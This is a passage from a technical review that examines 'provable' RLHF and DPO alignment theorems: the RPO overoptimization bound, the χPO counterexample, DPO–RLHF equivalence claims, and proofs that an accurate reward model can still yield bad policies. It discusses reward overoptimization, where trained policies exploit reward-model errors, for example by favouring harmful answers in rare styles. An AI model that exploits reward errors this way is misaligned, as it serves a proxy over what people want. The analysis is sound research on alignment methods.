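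Of the words in these titles, "aligned" has the technical meaning furthest from its everyday one. In the theorems above, it means a high average score on a reward that the theory assumes or a developer supplies, or success in a game for votes. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a similar habit in fairness research, where researchers gave simple statistical equations names from legal doctrine, such as "disparate impact". They warn that this may mislead policymakers about how easily a system can be made fair. A reader who takes "provable alignment" to mean a proof that a model will do what people want makes the same kind of mistake. Training may also fail to raise the assumed reward as intended, because DPO is equivalent to RLHF only under certain conditions.

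In the experiments, models supply the preferences behind the word "provably". The UltraFeedback labels that Li, Qian and colleagues describe as human preferences derive from scores that GPT-4 gave to the responses. In their simulated deployment, another trained reward model serves as the true reward. Li, Ju and Shroff take both helpfulness and safety scores from published reward models, and they also use such proxy models to evaluate the trained policies.

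The safety limit applies to an average. In the paper's example, the model can give a helpful but unsafe answer with a safety score of −0.7 or a safe but unhelpful one with a score of 0.3. The average is zero when the model gives the unsafe answer 30% of the time, and the method provably converges to this policy, which is the optimal one.

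## A worked case: the proof that a fine-tuning term prevents overoptimization

This section follows one of the thirteen papers from its title to its training runs, because its theorem has explicit constants and its method runs on language models. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a theoretical algorithm, proves a bound for it, and then shows that under a further assumption the algorithm is equivalent to DPO with an extra term. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term trains the model to imitate the responses that raters preferred, and the paper's subtitle calls it "implicitly an adversarial regularizer".

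### Judging a policy by its least favourable reward

The paper traces overoptimization to kinds of response that hardly occur in the comparisons, where the learned reward may be far too high. The theoretical algorithm guards against this by pessimism. It judges each policy by the reward function that makes it look worst, among those that still fit the data reasonably well:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y^0)\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+L(r)\Big\}.$$

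Here $y$ is a response from the policy $\pi$ and $y^0$ is a response from a fixed baseline policy. The fitting error $L(r)$ is the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the $N$ comparisons. The formula subtracts the baseline's reward because comparisons only provide information about differences in reward.

In the inner minimum, the policy is fixed and the reward function can score its responses low. If those responses resemble ones that raters liked, the low scores contradict the votes and $L(r)$ goes up. For unfamiliar responses there are no votes to contradict, so the minimizing reward function can score them as low as the class allows. A policy that depends on unfamiliar responses therefore gets a poor value. The number $\eta$ sets the relative weight of the two parts, and a larger $\eta$ lets the chosen reward function depart further from the votes.

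### Theorem 5.3 and its proof

The theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a class $\mathcal R$ that contains the true reward $r^\star$, and values between 0 and $R$ for every reward function in the class. It also needs a coverage coefficient. Write $e_r(y,y')$ for the error that a reward function $r$ makes about the difference in true reward between two responses. Then

$$C=\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y^0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[e_r(y,y^0)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[e_r(y,y')^2]}},$$

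or zero if this is negative. It compares the error on the responses of a comparison policy $\pi$ with the error on the pairs in the dataset. For any comparison policy with a finite $C$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathrm{KL}}{4\sqrt N},\qquad \iota=\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N_\varepsilon/\delta)}.$$

KL is the divergence of the comparison policy from the reference policy, averaged over prompts. The covering number $\mathcal N_\varepsilon$, a measure of the size of the class $\mathcal R$, is the number of reward functions needed so that every function in $\mathcal R$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them, where $\varepsilon=1/(6(1+e^R)N)$. The theorem also fixes the algorithm's two settings at $\beta=1/\sqrt N$ and $\eta=\sqrt{24}\,\iota/((1+e^R)^2\sqrt N)$.

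The proof takes four steps. The learned policy has the highest pessimistic value, so its value is at least that of the comparison policy. The true reward is one of the candidates in the minimum, so the learned policy's pessimistic value is also no higher than its value under $r^\star$. Together these facts give

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\mathbb E[e_r(y,y^0)]-\tfrac1\eta\big(L(r)-L(r^\star)\big)\Big\}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

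The learned policy's responses no longer appear, and only those of the comparison policy and the baseline remain. This is why the data don't need to cover bad policies.

Let $\Delta$ be the root mean square of $e_r$ on the dataset's pairs. A reward function with a large $\Delta$ fits the votes worse than the true reward function does, by at least $2\kappa^2\Delta^2-3\iota^2/N$. Here $\kappa=1/(1+e^R)^2$ is a lower limit on the slope of the curve $\sigma$, which turns reward differences into votes. By the definition of coverage, the error on the comparison policy is at most $C\Delta$. This leaves $C\Delta-2\kappa^2\Delta^2/\eta$ to bound, which is a parabola in $\Delta$ with a peak of $C^2\eta/(8\kappa^2)$. A small $\eta$ lowers the peak but increases the leftover term $3\iota^2/(\eta N)$, and the prescribed $\eta$ makes the two equal when $C=1$.

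The constants in this argument are not exact. One step assumes that the squared Hellinger distance between two sets of vote probabilities is at least as large as their squared total variation distance. If one reward function predicts a 60–40 vote and another predicts 40–60, the paper's definitions give a squared Hellinger distance of 0.020 and a squared total variation distance of 0.040, so the inequality needs an extra factor of two. Repairing that step alone turns $C^2+1$ into $2C^2+1$. As $N$ grows, the bound still shrinks at the same rate. The calculations below use the published version.

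### Swapping max and min

Nobody can run the maximin algorithm directly on a language model, because it would have to find a new worst-case reward for every policy it considered. Liu and colleagues therefore reverse the order, fixing the reward first and then finding the best policy for it. For a fixed reward, the best policy under a KL penalty has the exact form given earlier, the reference policy times $e^{r/\beta}$, so the inner problem needs no separate optimization.

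Reversing the order can change the answer. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the class contains two reward functions, one that gives 1 to A and 0 to B, and one that does the reverse. For simplicity, this example ignores the data, the baseline and the KL penalty. If the policy is chosen before the reward function, the best policy answers A half the time, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. If the reward function is chosen first, the best policy always gives the response that function rewards, and gets 1. But that policy guarantees only 0, because the other function gives the same response 0. The discrepancy disappears if the class also contains the average of the two functions, which gives 0.5 to both responses.

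Assumption 5.5 generalizes this remedy. Write $\phi(\pi,r)$ for the expression in braces in the maximin formula. The class must be compact, and $\phi$ must be "convex-like": for any two reward functions $r_1,r_2$ and any weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the class must contain an $r_3$ with

$$\phi(\pi,r_3)\le\alpha\,\phi(\pi,r_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\phi(\pi,r_2)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem then implies that the two orders have the same value, and the KL penalty ensures that they also lead to the same policy.

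Linear rewards meet the convexity condition, since a weighted average of two linear functions is linear. The average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of a third network of the same size, so the class used in practice isn't guaranteed to meet the condition. Liu and colleagues also mention Lipschitz functions, whose values cannot change faster than a fixed rate. This class is convex, but its covering number is far less manageable than that of linear rewards. The logarithm grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ for inputs with $d$ dimensions, and since $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/N$, the bound of Theorem 5.3 doesn't go to zero for any $d$.

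### The resulting loss

Substituting the exact policy into the reversed problem, and replacing the reward by the policy that is optimal for it, gives a loss that a developer can minimize directly:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RPO}}(\pi)=\eta\beta\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y^0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y^0\mid x)\big]+\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi).$$

The last term is the DPO loss, averaged over the comparisons. The other term rewards the policy for giving high probability to the baseline's responses. When the baseline is the dataset's preferred responses, this term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). RPO takes almost no more computation than DPO, which already calculates the probability of each preferred response. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had combined preference training with imitation,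 and their contribution is the theoretical justification.

DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so it can lower both as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. The lost probability must then go to responses outside the comparisons. Changing $\beta$ adjusts how strongly each comparison affects the policy, while the imitation term changes the direction of the update.

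The paper illustrates this with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which a rater preferred a to b. The DPO loss is at its minimum once b has probability zero, no matter how the remaining probability is divided between a and c. So a policy can fit the data perfectly and still give the worthless response c half the time. RPO also maximizes the probability of a, so its policy always gives a.

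This protection would fail if the rater had instead compared b with c and preferred b. RPO would then always answer b, for a true reward of 0.5, although the untrained reference policy averages 0.675. The theorem allows this because no comparison involves a, so $C$ is infinite for every comparison policy that uses a, including the reference policy.

### The bound with numbers in it

UltraFeedback, the larger of the paper's two datasets, has about 60,000 prompts, so let $N=60{,}000$. Let $R=1$, $C=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, which are favorable values for the theorem. With $R=1$, raters prefer the best possible answer to the worst at most 73% of the time, and $C=1$ means that reward functions are about as accurate on the comparison policy as on the data. Let the reward be a linear function of 4,096 features, the number used in the one-pass experiments of Li, Qian and colleagues, instead of a network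 with billions of weights.

If the features and the weights are vectors of length at most 1, a standard count limits the covering number to $(3/\varepsilon)^{4096}$. Here $1/\varepsilon=6\times3.718\times60{,}000$, about 1.34 million, so the logarithm is about $4{,}096\times15.2\approx62{,}000$ and $\iota$ is about 250. The bound without the KL term is

$$\frac{2.449\times13.83\times2\times250}{4\times245}\approx17.$$

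No gap can exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound is vacuous.

The KL term adds $\mathrm{KL}/245$, which is small if the comparison policy stays close to the reference but need not be otherwise. The model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.2*, a separate DPO run that started from one of the paper's reference models, implies that the reference model's average log-probability for a preferred response is about −298. A comparison policy that always gave the same such response to a given prompt would have a KL of about 298, so the KL term alone would add about 1.2.

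The bound falls slowly with more data, dropping below 1 at about 25 million comparisons and reaching 0.1 at about 3 billion. If it scaled only as $1/\sqrt N$, it would reach 0.1 at 1.8 billion, but $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $N$ grows, which raises $\iota$ to about 327.

The table shows what happens when one or two inputs change. All rows leave out the KL term.

| Setting | Bound on the gap | Largest possible gap |
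|---|---|---|
| $R=1$, $C=1$, 4,096 features, $N=60{,}000$ | 17 | 1 |
| Best possible coverage, $C=0$ | 8.6 | 1 |
| 50 features | 1.9 | 1 |
| 7 billion weights of 16 bits each | 19,000 | 1 |
| $R=5$, with weight vectors up to length 5 | 32,000 | 5 |
| $R=5$, with the exact minimum slope of $\sigma$ | 220 | 5 |

The row for 7 billion weights counts every possible setting of a network the size of the one trained in the paper. The last two rows depend on the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which is 14 at $R=1$ and about 22,000 at $R=5$. The proof makes this factor larger than necessary, because the smallest slope of $\sigma$ between $-R$ and $R$ is $e^R/(1+e^R)^2$, which is $e^R$ times the paper's $\kappa$. Using the exact slope divides the factor by $e^R$, but the result still grows roughly like $e^R$.

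A range of 5 is not extreme. In the same Hugging Face run, which used $\beta=0.2$, the learned rewards of preferred and rejected responses differed by 4.1 on average. This gap does not measure the true reward, but the theorem requires every reward function in the class, including the learned one, to stay between 0 and $R$. A class containing this run's learned reward would therefore need an $R$ of at least 4.1.

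### Rates, constants and the factor in R

Theorists can reasonably reply that the paper's stated goal is a number of comparisons polynomial in $1/\text{gap}$ and logarithmic in the size of the reward class, and that a worst-case proof of this kind will normally have loose constants. The form of the bound is the informative part: the bound shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, and it requires coverage of the comparison policy only. The four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues shows that picking the response with the highest fitted reward has no such guarantee. On this view, the theorem explains why pessimism is a sound design but is unsuitable for calculating the error of a particular model.

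The reply works for the theorem as theory, but accepting it means conceding that the proof provides no assurance about a model trained on 60,000 comparisons. A developer who reads "provably mitigating" may well expect some. The reply also doesn't cover the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, because that factor depends exponentially on $R$, which is a quantity in the problem.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) later addressed that exponential factor. It points out that large reward ranges are common in practice, because one response is often almost certain to beat another. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, needs a number of samples that does not grow exponentially with the range, which refutes an earlier conjecture that the exponential might be unavoidable. The paper also argues that the exponential reflects a real limitation of the older algorithms, not only weak analysis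 of them.

SE-POPO achieves this through exploration, collecting new comparisons as it learns. RPO learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more informative pairs, so SE-POPO's result doesn't improve the bound in Theorem 5.3. Even without the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, that bound would be about 1.25 in the example with $R=1$, because of the 4,096 features.

### The settings in the theorem and in the code

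Under the numbers above, the theorem sets $\eta$ to about 0.36 and $\beta$ to about 0.004. In the experiments, Liu and colleagues chose $\eta=0.005$ by comparing results on held-out data. They took $\beta$ from the Alignment Handbook, a published set of training recipes, using 0.01 for their first series of models and 0.05 for their second.

The tuned $\eta$ is about 70 times smaller than the theorem's value for $R=1$. A larger reward range could account for this, since the theorem's $\eta$ falls quickly as $R$ rises and equals 0.005 when $R$ is about 3.5. The bound is then around 1,500. Nobody knows the range of the true reward, so developers cannot calculate $\eta$ from the theorem and have to tune it.

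The comparison also depends on whether the code uses 0.005 as $\eta$ or as the weight of the whole imitation term. If it is $\eta$, the formula gives the imitation term a weight of $\eta\beta=0.00005$ in the first series. At the start of training, the DPO term pulls on the log-probability of each preferred response with a weight of $\beta/2=0.005$, a hundred times as much. If 0.005 is instead the weight of the whole imitation term, the two weights start out equal and the effective $\eta$ is 0.5, not far from the theorem's 0.36. The smaller weight is more likely, since the paper gives 0.005 as the value of $\eta$.

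In the theorem, the equivalence with the maximin algorithm also requires the exact minimum of the loss over a convex-like class, but the experiments trained all the weights of a nonlinear network for one pass through the data in the first series and two in the second.

### The experiments

Both series used models with about 7 billion parameters. In the first, Liu and colleagues started with a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and trained it on UltraFeedback. In the second, they started with a similarly fine-tuned Gemma model and used a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. In each series, they trained one model with DPO and one with RPO, keeping the other settings the same.

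The paper first tracks the log-probability of the preferred responses during training. It fell steadily under DPO and stayed notably higher under RPO, which the paper presents as evidence of less overoptimization. But the imitation term directly maximizes this log-probability, so it would rise whether or not the answers improved. Showing that overoptimization had lessened would require independent judgments of the answers at several points in training.

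Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge quality. They generated answers to 200 test prompts per series, asked GPT-4 for a win, loss or tie, discarded verdicts they considered unusable, and kept 150. They also ran two public benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a preview version of GPT-4 rates a model's answer above one generated by that same version, and the rate used here is corrected for length.

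| Test | Mistral series | Gemma series |
|---|---|---|
| RPO's win rate against DPO, 150 prompts | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench, RPO and DPO | 7.38 and 7.28 | 7.92 and 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, RPO and DPO | 23.28% and 21.15% | 15.51% and 15.36% |

With 150 prompts, the standard error of a 56% win rate is $\sqrt{0.56\times0.44/150}$, or about 4 percentage points. The 95% interval is 48% to 64%, and for the Gemma series it is 46% to 62%. Ties make the true intervals somewhat narrower, but neither result clearly rules out an even match. DPO alone beat the Mistral reference model 77.3% of the time and RPO beat it 79.0%, so most of the improvement comes from what the two methods share.

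All the differences in the table favour RPO, which is mild evidence of a small benefit. But the training settings list only one random seed, so we cannot tell whether the differences come from the method or from chance. GPT-4 also supplied the scores behind the UltraFeedback labels, so in the Mistral series the judge is closely related to the source of the training labels.

The largest gain came in a different experiment, where RPO solved 49.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and DPO solved 45.3%. RPO also scored higher on the easier of two sets of science questions, by 79.1% to 75.7%, and matched DPO on a standard set of programming tasks. For these tests, Liu and colleagues changed the loss by dividing the imitation term by the length of the response, giving it a weight of 0.2 and setting $\beta$ to 0.5, fifty times its value in the first Mistral run. The gain on mathematics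 may be real, but it came from a loss that the theorem does not analyse.

Liu and colleagues write that the win rates match their theory. But the theorem limits how far RPO can fall short of a policy that the data cover, and it gives no such limit for DPO. It would be compatible with RPO beating DPO by 6 points or losing to it.

### The plot of prompt embeddings

The benchmarks use different prompts from the training data, and the paper has a further result for this case. Let $d_0$ be the distribution of training prompts and $d_1$ the distribution of new ones. Corollary 5.8 multiplies the bound by

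$$C_\infty=\sup_x\frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)},$$

the largest factor by which any prompt is more common in the new setting. To argue that this number is bounded, Liu and colleagues converted the prompts into embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that represent a text's meaning. They found the two directions along which the training embeddings had the largest components and plotted all the prompts on those two axes. The benchmark prompts fell among the training prompts, from which the paper concludes that the condition approximately holds.

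A plot like this could provide evidence against the condition, but it cannot establish it. If the ratio is at most 10 for full prompts, it is also at most 10 after projection onto two axes, so benchmark points far outside the training cloud would have suggested that the condition fails. But two sets of prompts can coincide on two axes and have nothing in common on the other 1,534. The plot is more likely to miss such differences because its axes reflect only the training prompts, not how the benchmarks differ from them.

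Overlap is also weak evidence about the size of the ratio. Suppose that 10% of benchmark prompts ask for a certain kind of legal advice, but only 1 in 10,000 training prompts does. The ratio for that kind of prompt as a whole is 1,000, so $C_\infty$ is at least 1,000. With 60,000 training prompts, about six training points would still lie in that region of the plot, so the benchmark points there would appear to overlap with the training data. In the worked example with $R=1$, the bound would rise from 17 to 17,000.

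## Proofs that contradict or limit other proofs

The link between RPO's proof and its training loss depends on the convex-like condition, which neural networks are not guaranteed to meet. Huang and colleagues, who proved the χPO bound, constructed a problem where the condition fails. In it, the class contains the true reward and the data cover a good policy, but DPO with an imitation term still does badly. They concluded that this combination is "insufficient to mitigate overoptimization." Their result is compatible with the theorem in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, despite the apparent conflict with its title, because Liu and colleagues assume the condition and the counterexample uses a class that does not meet it.

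### The counterexample

The problem has two equally common prompts, each with four possible responses. The class contains only two reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and $r_1$ is the true one. On the main prompt, with $n$ comparisons in the dataset, the values are:

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Reward under $r_1$ | Reward under $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
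| $a_1$ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3$ | the rest | 0 | 0 |

The responses in the dataset come from the reference policy, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ may never appear. This happens with probability $(1-1/n)^{2n}$, about 13% for large $n$. In that case, all the votes concern $a_0$ and $a_3$, and the two reward functions fit them equally well.

The comparison policy always answers $a_0$. The data cover this policy well, since it only doubles that response's probability. The maximin algorithm handles this problem. It scores a policy that favours $a_2$ with $r_1$, which gives $a_2$ zero reward, and a policy that favours $a_1$ with $r_2$, so it selects $a_0$.

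RPO's loss comes from the reverse order, in which the reward is fixed first. Because $r_1$ and $r_2$ are mirror images, the loss is the same for both. The imitation term cannot break the tie at any weight, because the two policies give $a_0$ and $a_3$ the same probabilities and swap those of $a_1$ and $a_2$. If training settles on $r_2$, the policy moves towards $a_2$, which is worthless. A rule that always chose $r_1$ would fail on the mirror problem, where $r_2$ is the true reward.

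A stronger KL penalty would hold the policy back, and the other prompt makes this costly. There both reward functions give $a_0$ a small reward, 0.038 for $n=10{,}000$, and the other responses nothing. A heavily penalized policy stays too close to the reference policy to earn much of it. For 10,000 comparisons and a tie that resolves the wrong way, the gaps to the comparison policy work out as follows:

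| $\beta$ | DPO with imitation | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

The untrained reference policy has a gap of 0.13, so training with the imitation term at $\beta=0.05$ makes the model worse. The best $\beta$ for that method leaves a gap of about 0.013. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of $\beta$ can bring the gap below $\log 2/(16\log n)$. Halving this limit would require going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million, whereas a bound that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ halves with four times the data.

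As in the earlier example with two reward functions, adding the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the class removes the problem. A large network may come close to expressing the average of any two reward functions it can represent, but neither paper measures how close. The counterexample therefore shows that RPO's guarantee doesn't extend to non-convex classes, but it doesn't show that RPO fails on an actual language model.

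### How χPO strengthens the penalty

DPO works with the logarithm of the ratio $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. χPO replaces the logarithm with a different "link function",

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

and clips the difference between the two responses' values of $\beta\phi(z)$ to the range from $-2R_{\max}$ to $2R_{\max}$. The extra $z$ has the effect of adding a second penalty to the KL penalty, the χ² divergence

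$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,(C^{\pi}-1).$$

The new penalty is the concentrability coefficient $C^\pi$, apart from an added constant and a factor of two. The KL part remains because the derivation requires every response to keep a positive probability. The KL part's weight can be any positive number up to 1 without changing the guarantee.

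KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, while $C^\pi$ averages the ratio itself. Suppose a trained policy gives a 10% probability to an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million. The KL divergence is about 1.1, but $C^\pi$ is about 10,000. $C^\pi$ is the relevant quantity for overoptimization because it appears in the limit given earlier, $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the data.

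This is the central step in the χPO proof. Leaving constants aside, the learned reward can overrate the trained policy by $\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\varepsilon}$, but the penalty subtracts $\beta C^{\hat\pi}$. The difference never exceeds $\varepsilon/(4\beta)$, however large $C^{\hat\pi}$ is, so the trained policy's coverage drops out of the bound. A KL penalty cannot cancel the error this way, because $C^{\hat\pi}$ can grow exponentially while the KL divergence grows slowly. What remains is

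$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}\varepsilon}+\beta\,C^{\pi^\star}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}.$$

The middle term is the loss from staying too close to the reference policy, and the last is the loss from relying too much on the learned reward. The choice of $\beta$ balances them.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the best policy under χPO's penalty raises any response's probability by at most a factor of 21, compared with about 485 million under KL alone. On the main prompt of the counterexample, χPO at this $\beta$ gives the worthless $a_2$ about 0.05% of the time, compared with 69% for DPO with imitation.

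### What χPO assumes instead

The χPO theorem doesn't require convexity, but it assumes the Bradley–Terry model and exact optimization. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty for the $\beta$ in use.

The limit $V_{\max}$ on learned reward differences implies that no policy in the class raises a response's probability by more than a factor of about $V_{\max}/\beta$, which amounts to all-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues argue that this doesn't assume the problem away, because the best policy under their penalty obeys such a limit anyway, and a proof that relied on the limit alone would give a looser bound. Under a KL penalty, the best policy may need a ratio of $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, in which case no class can both contain it and have good coverage.

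The theorem also assumes that the reference policy generated the responses. A developer who trains a new model on PRISM's comparison of answers from Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4 doesn't meet this condition. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) aims to remove the need to know where the data came from. Its guarantee also requires only that the data cover the comparison policy, but the paper proves it for the tabular setting, with finitely many prompts and responses.

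The theorem gives a reason to prefer one penalty over another, but it puts no useful limit on a trained model's error, because the χPO bound was also vacuous in the earlier calculation with 10,000 comparisons.

### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset for summarizing Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summary beat a baseline. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three random seeds. An epoch is one pass through the data.

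| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO collapses when the penalty is weak but χPO doesn't, as the theory predicts. This is better evidence than the RPO experiments, because the differences are many times the standard errors and the training runs were designed to provoke overoptimization.

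But the same $\beta$ imposes a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, so each row compares a more restrained policy with a less restrained one. A developer who tunes both methods would compare their best results, 56.5% and 55.8%, a difference well within the noise. On this evidence, χPO's benefit is that badly chosen settings do less harm. The experiment covers one small model and one task. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), which compares another DPO variant with both methods, also relies mainly on one dataset and one model.

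### No such guarantee for general preferences

For general preferences, the target is again the equilibrium of a game for votes. Without a KL penalty, this equilibrium is a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of the votes. Huang and colleagues prove that data can cover a minimax winner and still not be enough to find one. They describe two problems that differ only in the raters' preferences. In both, the data cover a winner with a probability ratio of at most 2, yet every learning method leaves a constant error on at least one of the problems, however many comparisons it gets.

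Suppose the data contain only responses A and B, which raters like equally, and a third response, C, never appears. In one possible world, raters prefer A to C 75% of the time and always prefer C to B, so no response beats A. In another, A and B are swapped. The data are identical in both worlds, so they can't be used to tell which one is real. A policy that always answers A would lose every vote to C in the second world. The best hedge is to give each response a third of the time, but always answering C still beats that policy 58% of the time in either world.

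The Bradley–Terry model excludes both worlds, because two responses with equal rewards must do equally well against C. That exclusion allows χPO to work with coverage of one policy. The theorem by Wu and colleagues for general preferences with fixed data doesn't contradict the impossibility result either, because it requires every response to appear in the data. Huang and colleagues give an iterative version of χPO for general preferences that requires only that, for any policy, the data cover some opponent that does nearly as well against it as the strongest opponent does.

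### Whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent

Theorems about the relation between DPO and RLHF also seem to conflict. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) proves that the two have the same set of optimal policies when the range of policies is suitably restricted. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, state that they optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the best RLHF policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. By the exact solution for that policy, this means

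$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r^\star(x,y_w)-r^\star(x,y_l)}{\beta}>0$$

for every pair in the data. The condition fails when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response.

The two results concern different versions of RLHF. The 2025 theorem compares DPO with RLHF on a reward learned from the same votes, so any peculiarity of the votes affects both methods alike. Yang and colleagues compare DPO with RLHF on the true reward.

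Their "if and only if" has a further problem, because the two halves of the proof treat the votes differently. Suppose the reference policy names Ramaphosa 10% of the time and Zuma 90%, the true rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. The best RLHF policy names Ramaphosa 23% of the time, so the condition fails. Raters prefer Ramaphosa in 73% of votes. If the dataset has many votes on this pair in that proportion, the DPO loss is also lowest at 23%, so the methods agree even though the condition fails. If it has a single vote, for Ramaphosa, the DPO loss keeps falling as his probability approaches 100%, so the methods disagree. But with a single vote they also disagree when the reference policy starts at 50% and the condition holds.

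The "if" half of the proof uses votes in Bradley–Terry proportions, and the "only if" half uses one fixed label per pair. If both halves used the same kind of data, whichever kind it was, the stated condition would make no difference. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that, under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy of the RLHF form is a point where the DPO loss has zero slope, though not necessarily its lowest point. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO can also give different results when the policy class does not contain the required policy.

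Yang and colleagues identify a real risk, that the KL penalty can preserve a reference policy's bad preference. They report that the condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$, but this figure depends on the scale of the reward. The average reward term in the condition was 0.20, which implies a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would then prefer the higher-reward response only 50.5% of the time. If the typical difference were 2, they would prefer it 88% of the time, and the condition would fail for about 30% of pairs, assuming a bell-shaped spread. Response length also matters, since a longer answer has a lower total probability even when it is better.

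The paper's remedy, CPO, adds a margin to the DPO loss, and its subtitle includes the phrase "provable alignment". CPO scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and DPO scored 28.9%. But the margin in the theorem is proportional to the reciprocal of the probability of a whole response. For a log-probability of −298, the average in the Hugging Face run described earlier, the reciprocal is about $10^{129}$. Nobody could train with a margin that large, so the experiment presumably used a rescaled probability, such as an average per token.

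### Accurate reward models and bad policies

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its error on held-out comparisons. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their ICML paper, examine whether a low error guarantees a good policy. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below $\epsilon$ on it leads to a policy with regret below $L$. Regret here is the difference in true expected reward between the best policy and the learned one, divided by the difference between the best and worst policies.

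Fluri and colleagues prove that if every possible response has a positive probability in the data, the distribution is safe for some small enough error $\epsilon$. They also prove that for any fixed $\epsilon$, the distribution is unsafe if some bad policy uses only responses that together make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data. The first theorem lets $\epsilon$ depend on the data, whereas the second fixes it in advance. In a one-step problem where the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an error of about $7\times10^{-8}$ or less. They prove that this threshold is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the best possible.

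In some cases no dataset is safe. If a chatbot can give harmful answers in a hundred styles that share no responses, at least one style must make up at most 1% of the data. A reward model can overrate that style and still have an average error of about 1%. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space.

They prove a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty. It applies if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad response a low enough probability, which they expect to be true of language models. Suppose the reference policy gives the emoji answer a probability of one in a million, and $\beta=0.05$. If the learned reward for that answer were only 0.69 higher than for all other answers, the trained policy would give it half the time, but the error would add less than one millionth to the average error.

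χPO's penalty changes this calculation. The learned reward of the emoji answer would have to be about 25,000 higher, which would raise the average error by 0.025 and far exceed any reasonable limit on rewards. Low error therefore provides some protection under the χ² penalty, provided the data come from the reference policy. Fluri and colleagues also have a negative theorem for any continuous penalty, but how rare the bad responses must be depends on the penalty.

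All these negative results are worst-case. A single misleading reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if training would almost never produce it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how far such cases explain real failures. They consider their theorems weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

### The largest possible gain

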